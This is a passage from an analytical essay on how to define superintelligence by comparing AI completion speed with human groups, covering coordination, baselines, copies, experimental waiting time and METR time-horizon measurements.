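Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the group is well coordinated. This sets a high standard, but even perfect coordination doesn't make λ equal to 1. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to try. One person would need 5.5 months on average. Ten well-coordinated people would try all ten at once and finish in a month. They would be 5.5 times as fast, so λ would be 0.74. If the ten chose their approaches at random without consulting each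 other, there would be a 35% chance that nobody tried the right one in the first month.

A real group sets a lower standard than an ideally coordinated one, but people can look up what a real laboratory did and when. Nobody can observe an ideally coordinated group of 10,000, so a rule that someone has to enforce should use a real group.

The word "expert" also needs a definition. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that a company's progress depends more on how good its top researchers are than on how good its typical ones are. If a field has 100,000 researchers, a random 10,000 of them would include only about ten of the top hundred, while the best 10,000 would include them all. On a problem that depends on one brilliant idea, the best 10,000 could be far faster. But people chosen only for talent may have the same strengths and share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins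 might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

### The group keeps getting better tools

People work faster with better tools, which now include AI, so an AI's speed factor can fall even if the AI doesn't change. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much this had increased each researcher's output. He assumed that researchers had previously spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. A standard economic model then gives a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. His central estimate is about 2.5, because some of the new code may be wordier or less useful. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

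AI tools speed up a whole laboratory less than they speed up its researchers, because experiments also need computer chips. Kwa cites Greenblatt's formula, in which multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. An AI ten times as fast as the laboratory without AI tools would then be only 5.6 times as fast as the laboratory with them.

Surveys also suggest that the baseline is rising. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work, the median answer was that they worked three times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025 and a twofold increase for March 2026, and expected a 2.5-fold increase by March 2027. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them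 by about 20%.

Limiting the group to tools that existed at a past date lets people compare AI systems from different years against the same group. Genewein and colleagues use 2010.

The main drawback of a frozen baseline is that it becomes harder to measure. In August 2025, METR began a new experiment that required programmers to do some of their work without AI. METR (2026) reported the following February that many more people than before had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. It will be even harder to find 10,000 scientists willing to work without anything invented since 2010.

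Freezing also makes some wins less impressive. In 2010, biologists could spend months or years working out the structure of one protein. The AI program AlphaFold can now often predict it in minutes. A new AI could beat the 2010 group at this task by running AlphaFold, but today's biologists can do that too.

Genewein and colleagues considered defining ASI as a system that performs virtually the same with or without the help of a large group of people. This "human obsolescence" test needs no cutoff date, and nobody would have to estimate how people perform without the AI. They rejected it because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, and because it could suggest that people no longer matter, even though people would still have to decide what is worth doing.

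Reporting two speed factors would avoid choosing a single baseline. One would compare the AI with a group using tools from a fixed date, to show progress over time. The other would compare it with a group using everything available today except the AI being tested, to show how much that AI adds.

### Firms and scientific fields as superintelligences

Large organizations already do things that no individual could, so perhaps superintelligence has existed for a long time. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 version of this argument by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Naam's example is Intel, where large teams of people and computers design microprocessors. Faster chips allow better simulations and design software, which help design still faster chips. He calls such companies self-improving superintelligences and points out that they haven't produced runaway growth. Google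 and Intel grew more slowly, in percentage terms, as they got larger.

The argument works against a definition that compares a system with one person and ignores breadth, since Intel is better at designing chips than any single engineer. But it fails if the definition compares the system with a group, because Intel is a group and can't outperform the best that a group of its size could do with the same tools.

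The exception is a definition that limits the group to the tools of a given year. A chip company in 2026, with modern software and AI, might design a chip in a tenth of the time an equally large company would need with 2010 technology. The 2026 company would fail a definition that requires winning at virtually all tasks, but it could meet one that covers only chip design. To exclude the company, the definition has to require that the AI do the work without a company full of engineers.

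Whether or not firms count as superintelligences, Naam's point about growth is a good reason not to assume that a system will improve itself explosively just because it meets the definition. But the slowing growth of large firms is weaker evidence about AI if firms slow down partly because people are hard to coordinate. Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results without years of training. Vinding's other bottlenecks, hardware production and energy, would affect automated researchers too.

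## Decide what counts as the AI and what its speed means

To calculate a speed factor, we also need to know how long the AI takes to finish the task. The speed at which it produces text is easy to measure but is an unreliable guide to this, because an AI can think quickly and still take a long time to finish.

Suppose a system writes 75 words a second and a person thinks at about 4 words a second. The system's thinking speed is about 19 times the person's. But suppose it also needs 50 times as many words to solve a problem, because it explores more dead ends and spells out steps that a person would skip. In an hour, the person gets through 14,400 words and solves the problem. The system has to write 720,000 words, which takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. If neither has to wait for anything,

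speed factor = (ratio of words per second) ÷ (ratio of words needed)

which is 18.75 ÷ 50, or about 0.4. Running more copies doesn't make any one of them faster. A million copies could still do as much work as 375,000 people, provided that the work consists of a very large number of separate problems.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

The best-known description of AI that is both fast and numerous comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He introduced it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks that take days or weeks. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, which take in information and generate actions at "roughly 10–100x human speed". The copies can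 work separately or together, and he calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The figure of 10–100 is a thinking speed. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei says that AI systems already ran at roughly this speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. So the AI of 2024 already met this part of the description, although it couldn't do a Nobel laureate's work. He adds that slow software or the physical world may limit how fast powerful AI can work, and he expects it to speed up biology only about tenfold.

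His numbers also vary. In the 2026 essay, he imagines a country of 50 million geniuses. He writes in a single sentence that AI can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that this country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The difference hardly matters in an essay about risk, but a definition would have to specify whether the factor is ten or several hundred, and what it measures.

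### The superhuman coder

A much more careful wording comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" as an AI that meets these conditions:

- With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent finishes coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer needs.
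- The agents can do the coding in any of the company's research areas, though they don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

A company with 1,000 research engineers would therefore need to be able to run 30,000 agents, and a task that takes its best engineer 30 hours would take an agent about one hour. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the factor of 30 refers to how fast an agent finishes tasks, not how fast it writes or "thinks". If an AI needed 50 times as many words as a person for the same task, it would have to write 6,000 words a second to qualify.

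The condition about research areas prevents a company from qualifying with 30,000 copies of one brilliant database engineer. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) words the condition as having "enough diversity of expertise" to do the same for other top coders with complementary skills.

### Exchange speed for copies

A company with a fixed amount of computing power can often choose between running a few fast copies of an AI and many slow ones. For example, it might be able to run 1,000 copies that each finish one task an hour. In a December 2025 correction to their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic said they should have treated different kinds of improvement separately.

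| Change | Copies | Tasks per copy per hour | Total tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each word costs half as much | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Each copy writes twice as fast, at the same cost per word | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Each task needs half as many words | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |

Writing faster doesn't change the total, but it helps when steps must happen in sequence. Needing fewer words is better, because each copy finishes sooner and the company can keep running all of them.

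The correction also assumes that making workers 30 times as fast is worth as much as having 900 times as many of them, which is equivalent to a λ of 0.5 for human groups. Together with the 30-fold increase in numbers, this makes superhuman coders equivalent to a 27,000-fold increase in the number of workers. If the work divided perfectly, the increase would be only 900-fold. Under the correction's assumption, a company that ran 27,000 human-speed agents for every engineer would get just as much done, but those agents wouldn't count as superhuman coders because none of them is fast. A drafter who cares only about when a project is finished should limit the total computing power and let the developer choose the mix of speed and numbers.

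Even superhuman coders would speed up AI research by less than 30 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would go about 100 times as fast but algorithms would improve only about five times as fast, since researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

### Later versions replace the speed factor with a preference

The AI Futures Project has since dropped the 30-fold requirements. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an "Automated Coder", which could replace all of a company's human coders and keep the company working at least as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI. It can use 5% of the company's computing power. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" must also be as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a staff of people who all matched the company's best researcher. It can use only 1% of the computing power for this work, because companies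 currently use less human labour for it than for coding.

In 2026 the group began to describe both milestones by what a company would prefer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that an Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

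A preference combines speed, quality, cost and number of copies, so nobody has to decide how many slow copies are worth one fast one. But companies won't face this choice, and their managers' guesses about what they would do are hard to check. A company could also prefer an AI that is slower than its staff but much cheaper. For a definition meant to be about speed, the 2025 wording is still better.

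### Set limits on cost, tools and human help

Without a cost limit, an AI could qualify years before anyone could afford to use it widely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the cost limit were a thousand times lower, an AI would meet it about five years later.

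A limit can be a share of a company's computing power, as in the superhuman coder definition, but then the same AI could fail at a small company and pass at a large one. Lifland and Jurkovic also reproduce a forecasting survey's rules for RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. Those rules limited the AI to the computing power one could buy with the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. This limit suits a claim that AI can replace workers better than it suits a claim about danger, since a government might pay far more than the going wage for a new weapon.

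The RE-Bench rules also banned unfair advantages for the AI, such as internet access that the people didn't have. They allowed the AI to make several attempts and submit the best one, because the people could check their scores too. But in the original RE-Bench study, the AI agents checked their scores about 25 to 37 times an hour, while the human experts checked 3.4 times an hour.

Outside such tests, someone usually has to work out which attempt is best. An AI that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Finding the successful attempt takes little time if a program can recognize it, but if an engineer has to study ten designs, those hours are part of the AI's completion time. An AI that does a 30-hour job in one hour has a speed factor of 30, but if a person then spends five hours checking and correcting the result, the speed factor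 falls to 5.

The definition should also specify how to average speeds. Suppose two tasks take an engineer ten hours each, and an AI does one in six minutes and the other in ten hours. Its speed factors are 100 and 1, which average 50.5. But the engineer needs 20 hours for both tasks and the AI needs 10.1, so the AI is only about twice as fast overall. It would meet a threshold of "30 times as fast on average" if we average the speed factors, but not if we divide the total times. Dividing total times is usually better, because a project isn't finished until the slow tasks are. Cost shows a similar gap. In Lifland and Jurkovic's reading of METR's early 2025 data, AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper on average.

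### Can copies of a median system count as a group?

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a system that is exactly as able as the median adult. The copies would easily beat 10,000 people at transcribing handwritten records, a task that most adults can do and that is easy to split up. Research is harder for them, partly because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Statisticians measure the effect of shared mistakes by the number of independent members that would be equally informative:

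effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of members and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group is. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who count as about ten independent voters.

AI errors can be much more correlated than that, even between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number of people to between 3 and 10. Models newer and better than GPT-4o may not solve the problem,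 because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

Discussion between copies can make their answers less varied. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of up to thirty copies, mostly of small open models. On difficult maths problems, thirty copies produced the equivalent of about six distinct answers when they revised their work without seeing one another's, but only 1.8 when they debated. On hard multiple-choice questions, the debating teams' answers were no more varied than a single agent's. Mixing different models helped. It also helped in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), where two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

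All of these experiments had several agents answer the same question. Shared errors do less damage when someone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Voters can't tell which model that is, but if the answers were mathematical proofs, a computer could often check which one was valid. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) points out that voting also works better on open-ended questions, because wrong answers tend to scatter. If 30 of 100 copies agree on the right answer and the other 70 are spread over twenty wrong ones, the right answer will usually get the most votes.

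It also matters whether the copies can divide the work. With a fixed computing budget, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that agent teams did up to 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating changing websites, where they could explore in parallel. On planning tasks with sequential steps, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Copies also have advantages that no human group has. Genewein and colleagues note that developers can copy an AI's memory along with its code, and that identical copies can directly share what they learn, even during training. In Brooks's example, training two new programmers took a month of a colleague's time. An AI that has spent a month learning a codebase could pass on everything it knows to 10,000 new copies at once. *Keep the Future Human* adds that copies don't get tired and developers can merge skills from separately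 trained networks.

This should make copies much easier to coordinate than people. But shared memory also spreads mistakes. If an AI misunderstands the codebase, all 10,000 copies will misunderstand it the same way. Developers could reduce this risk by training groups of copies differently, which Amodei suggests as a way to make them specialists.

Copying a system can't supply an ability that every copy lacks. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, at least one of 10,000 copies will almost certainly find it. But if the proof depends on an idea that none of them can reach, even a million copies will fail. So copies of a truly median system could meet a speed-based definition that covers only divisible work within a median adult's ability. They couldn't meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI unless they could learn to do expert work in almost every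 field.

However, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI that reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks to already be superhuman at many of them. A million copies of that system could beat large groups of experts at those tasks and still lose to them at others.

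## Choose the tasks and count the time that thinking cannot shorten

A definition that requires an AI to be faster at "science and engineering" covers jobs with very little in common. A mathematician with a theorem to prove waits for almost nothing, while a company with a drug to test may wait years for results from its patients. Faster thinking helps the mathematician far more, so a drafter should list the kinds of work separately:

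- Proofs need only a computer, which can often check the result too. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the whole research process can stay inside computation.
- Software is similar until people have to use it. A fault that appears only after a month of use takes a month to find.
- Computing experiments, such as training a new AI model, take as long as the chips need.
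- Laboratory work has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish, which Amodei notes can take days or weeks.
- Trials on people often take years, or decades if the question is about long-term effects.
- Construction depends on materials, machinery and permits.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law dates from 1967 and was originally about computers. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. Similarly, if a project is part thinking and part waiting, faster thinking shortens only the thinking part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work with AI.

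Suppose the human group spends a fraction w of its time waiting and the rest, 1 − w, thinking. An AI thinks s times as fast but has to wait just as long. Its thinking takes (1 − w)/s of the group's total time and its waiting takes w, so:

speed factor = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

As s increases, the thinking time shrinks towards zero and the speed factor approaches 1/w. If 30% of a project is waiting, even an AI that thinks infinitely fast can finish it only 3.3 times as fast as the group.

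| Share of the group's time spent waiting | Highest possible speed factor | Thinking speed needed for a speed factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 | 11 times |
| 5% | 20 | 19 times |
| 9% | 11 | 91 times |
| 10% | 10 | Infinite |
| 30% | 3.3 | Impossible |

Waiting here means time when the project can't move on, however fast anyone thinks. If people write up their methods while the cells grow, writing faster doesn't shorten the project.

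*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) works through a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of physical work. Three of those 12 months are biological processes that nobody can speed up. If an AI does only the thinking, 100 times as fast, the project takes 12.2 months, which is about 3 times as fast overall. If robots also do the other nine months of physical work 25 times as fast, the project takes 3.6 months, which is 10 times as fast overall. The biological processes then take up 83% of the time, compared with 8% originally.

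Both speeds come from the most favourable results for individual tasks, and most of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed thought these speeds were too high for designing and carrying out experiments. In practice, too, speeding up one step can speed up the whole project much less. One commercial laboratory claims to produce publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, 90 times as fast, but by its own figures the average time to publication fell only from about two years to one.

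The ceiling also depends on the size of the human group. Suppose a project needs 1,000 person-years of thinking, which can be divided evenly among any number of people, followed by a three-year trial. A hundred people finish in 13 years, so an AI could be at most 4.3 times as fast. Ten thousand people need only 0.1 years for the thinking and finish in 3.1 years, so an AI could be at most about 3% faster.

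This creates a problem for the definition by Genewein and colleagues, in which a group of humans works for ten years and an ASI should be at least ten times as fast. If the group uses all ten years, the AI can't reach that factor on any task with more than one year of unavoidable waiting. If the task requires following patients for eight years, the AI can be at most 1.25 times as fast. They also accept that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for their experiments. So either "virtually all" tasks has to exclude a lot of medicine, or the factor of ten has to apply only to thinking.

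### A drug that AI found quickly

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on, at the end of 2019, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that getting from the protein to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this stage traditionally takes two and a half to four years, so the AI-assisted team was about 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast.

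In July 2026 the company announced the launch of its Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. It plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028 and to have initial results by December 2029. If all goes well, approval could come by September 2030. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that once a company has a candidate drug, it moves at the same pace as everyone else.

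On that schedule, the whole project will take about 129 months, 111 of them after the discovery stage. With a traditional discovery stage it would have taken 141 to 159 months, so AI will have made the project only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. Even if an AI had found the drug instantly, the project would have been at most 1.4 times as fast.

Some of those 111 months could be avoided. About four years pass between the launch of the trial and approval, but each patient takes the drug for only one year, and recruitment takes more than two. With enough hospitals and willing patients, recruitment could take weeks. Much of the delay in publishing research is also queueing. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. A drafter has to decide whether to treat such delays as fixed. If so, the same AI will have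 a higher speed factor in a country with quicker regulators.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei uses an idea from economics to explain why very intelligent AI wouldn't speed everything up equally. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and lists five things that can limit the benefit: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and physical laws.

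These limits affect a speed factor in different ways. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, so the AI and the group would both fail at that task, leaving no speed factor to calculate. People could change the legal requirements for trials, unlike physical limits such as the speed of light.

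Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology rather than a hundredfold one because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce, and each round takes time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up. This is because ten years leaves time for several rounds of experiments, with a huge number running side by side in each.

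This is an increase in how much gets done, which can happen without any single project finishing sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* connects it with Gustafson's law, which was proposed in 1988 in response to Amdahl's law and holds that extra capacity can go into doing more work in the same time. An AI that developed 100 drugs in the ten years people need for one would have a speed factor of 1 on each drug. If the task were to develop all 100, and people could manage only ten at a time, its speed factor would be 10.

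### Better thinking can shorten the wait

Amdahl's law assumes that the AI runs the same experiments as people would, but a better scientist might need fewer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones. AI researchers could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

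Trials could get shorter too. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes many patients. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He points out that the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked very well, were approved in nine months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper includes a model in which thinking can partly replace physical work and equipment:

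research effort = (thinking)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3

In this model, 100 times as much thinking with the same physical inputs makes research effort about 25 times as large, and more thinking would increase it without limit. But the exponent of 0.7 comes from labour's share of spending on research and development, which reflects what researchers cost and doesn't show how well they could do without experiments. The model also measures overall progress, which can continue in mathematics and computing even if medicine stands still. Under a definition with a fixed list of tasks, progress in mathematics can't make up for an unfinished drug trial.

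The evidence from AI research is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and reached different conclusions under different models. In the model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, extra thinking might achieve little without more computing power.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that even a superintelligence would have to test its hypotheses at the speed of the physical world, and that most of them would fail. This is probably right, but it leaves open how many rounds of testing a superintelligence would need. If people need ten one-year rounds and the AI needs two, the AI can be up to five times as fast even though each round still takes a year.

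### Does the AI's learning time count?

A similar dispute concerns how quickly AI can learn. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because much of the learning has to happen in real organizations doing real tasks. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned this in their April 2025 conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She suggested that AI might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and transfer them to messier work. In her example, 10 million practice runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from 10 million to 10,000. At 10,000 examples a year, collecting them would take one year instead of a thousand.

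Narayanan agreed that successful transfer, or convincing simulations, would count against his view. He would be most persuaded if developers built a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a lab. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often on synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. This suggests that developers are investing in something like Cotra's route, but not that it will work for every job.

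A definition should treat the AI's learning and the people's education the same way. One fair rule is to ignore what either side learned before receiving the task and count the time it spends learning afterwards. Under this rule, if an AI needs two years of practice in hospitals before it can start on a new operation, those two years count toward its completion time.

### Three ways to count the time

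A definition can measure thinking time, total time, or both. Suppose a project takes a human group 40 months, including 12 months of waiting for experiments. One AI thinks 100 times as fast as the group but runs the same experiments. Another thinks only four times as fast but designs experiments that take a quarter as long.

| | Human group | Fast thinker | Better experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
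| Thinking | 28 months | 0.3 months | 7 months |
| Waiting | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total | 40 months | 12.3 months | 10 months |
| Speed factor, thinking only | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| Speed factor, all time | 1 | 3.3 | 4 |

If only thinking time counts, the fast thinker easily passes a threshold of 10, even though the better experimenter delivers the result first. This way of counting suits a claim about how much intellectual work AI can take over from people. But it gives no credit for avoiding an experiment, and a developer could improve its system's score by classifying slow steps as waiting.

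If all time counts, neither AI reaches 10. This rule is useful to a government worried about a new weapon, which most needs to know when the weapon could be ready. However, an AI far better than any human biologist would not count as superintelligent under this rule, while one that only writes software would. The rule also rewards developers for skipping safety checks, so the quality bar has to include those checks.

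Reporting both figures gives readers the most information, but a definition still needs a rule for combining them. Because unavoidable waiting lowers the all-time figure, requiring both to reach 10 will usually give the same result as counting all time, and requiring only one to reach 10 will usually give the same result as counting only thinking. Setting a different threshold for each, such as 20 for thinking and 3 for all time, avoids this overlap, and the fast thinker would then pass while the better experimenter would fail.

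### How a narrow system can qualify

AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doing this by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. Because AlphaFold predicts protein structures vastly faster than any group of people, a definition of superintelligence that requires such speed only on "a scientific task" would include it. Genewein and colleagues exclude it from ASI by requiring superhuman ability across virtually all tasks.

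Splitting research into small tasks causes a similar problem. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a system that wrote Wikipedia-style scientific articles in eight minutes each, compared with 10 to 40 hours for a human editor, a speed factor of 75 to 300. Yet the researchers they surveyed rated combining existing knowledge as one of the least time-consuming parts of a project. A system could therefore get a very high speed factor on a test of such tasks while barely shortening any project.

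Tasks whose results are quick and easy to test also favour systems that try huge numbers of options. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* observes that intelligence adds less when trial and error is easy. AI-assisted proofs show that such work can still be important, but a list of only these tasks wouldn't show whether the system could run a laboratory.

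A drafter can guard against all this by using whole projects and requiring one system to pass separately in each kind of work. The thresholds can't all be 10, because waiting limits the possible speedup to less than that in some kinds of work, but they can be about equally demanding. For example, if 30% of the group's time is waiting, a system must think 21 times as fast as the group to finish 3 times as fast, which is close to the 19 times needed to finish 10 times as fast when only 5% is waiting.

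## Measure the speed against people

Calculating a speed factor requires knowing how long the human group and the AI each take to do equally good work, and testers rarely have both times. They have timed individual workers on tasks lasting a few hours, compared what people and AI produce in the same number of hours, matched AI systems against small teams, and tracked how fast AI companies improve their models.

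### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's human time. If three people finish in 4, 6 and 9 hours and a fourth gives up, the human time is 6 hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

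probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 12 hours and b is 0.6. The AI would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take people 71 minutes, which is close to what 虎嗅网 reported for GPT-6, and a 99% chance on tasks that take them 20 seconds. The last figure is unreliable, since METR says that measuring 99% horizons would require many more tasks, including very short ones. But a definition that requires an AI to outperform people "reliably" may depend on a success rate that nobody has measured.

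A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long they take the AI, so it isn't enough to calculate a speed factor. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the setup and with the company running the model.

Running more copies of an AI may not extend its horizon much either. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

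### Time horizons in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates based on 228 tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
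| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on the period chosen, since a year of growth from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would give 37 hours at the 131-day rate and 92 hours at the 89-day rate. Forecasts also depend on the tasks, since METR's previous set of 170 tasks had given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 instead of 89.

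METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026 to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

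### Errors in the human times

The human times are less reliable than the curves make them appear. *Time Horizon 1.1* includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is stable because an error that affects every task equally cancels out of a growth rate, but it doesn't cancel out of a speed factor. If the true human time is 2.3 times the estimate, the true speed factor is also 2.3 times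 its estimate.

Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that it does, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to projects of a year or more requires assuming that difficulty doesn't rise unevenly at those lengths too.

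Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, and the correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

### Shorter horizons on real research

AI does worse on the work that researchers give it than on METR's tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks.

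Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that Intel was already a superintelligence, makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He converts models' benchmark scores into METR-style horizons and compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. By his figures, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

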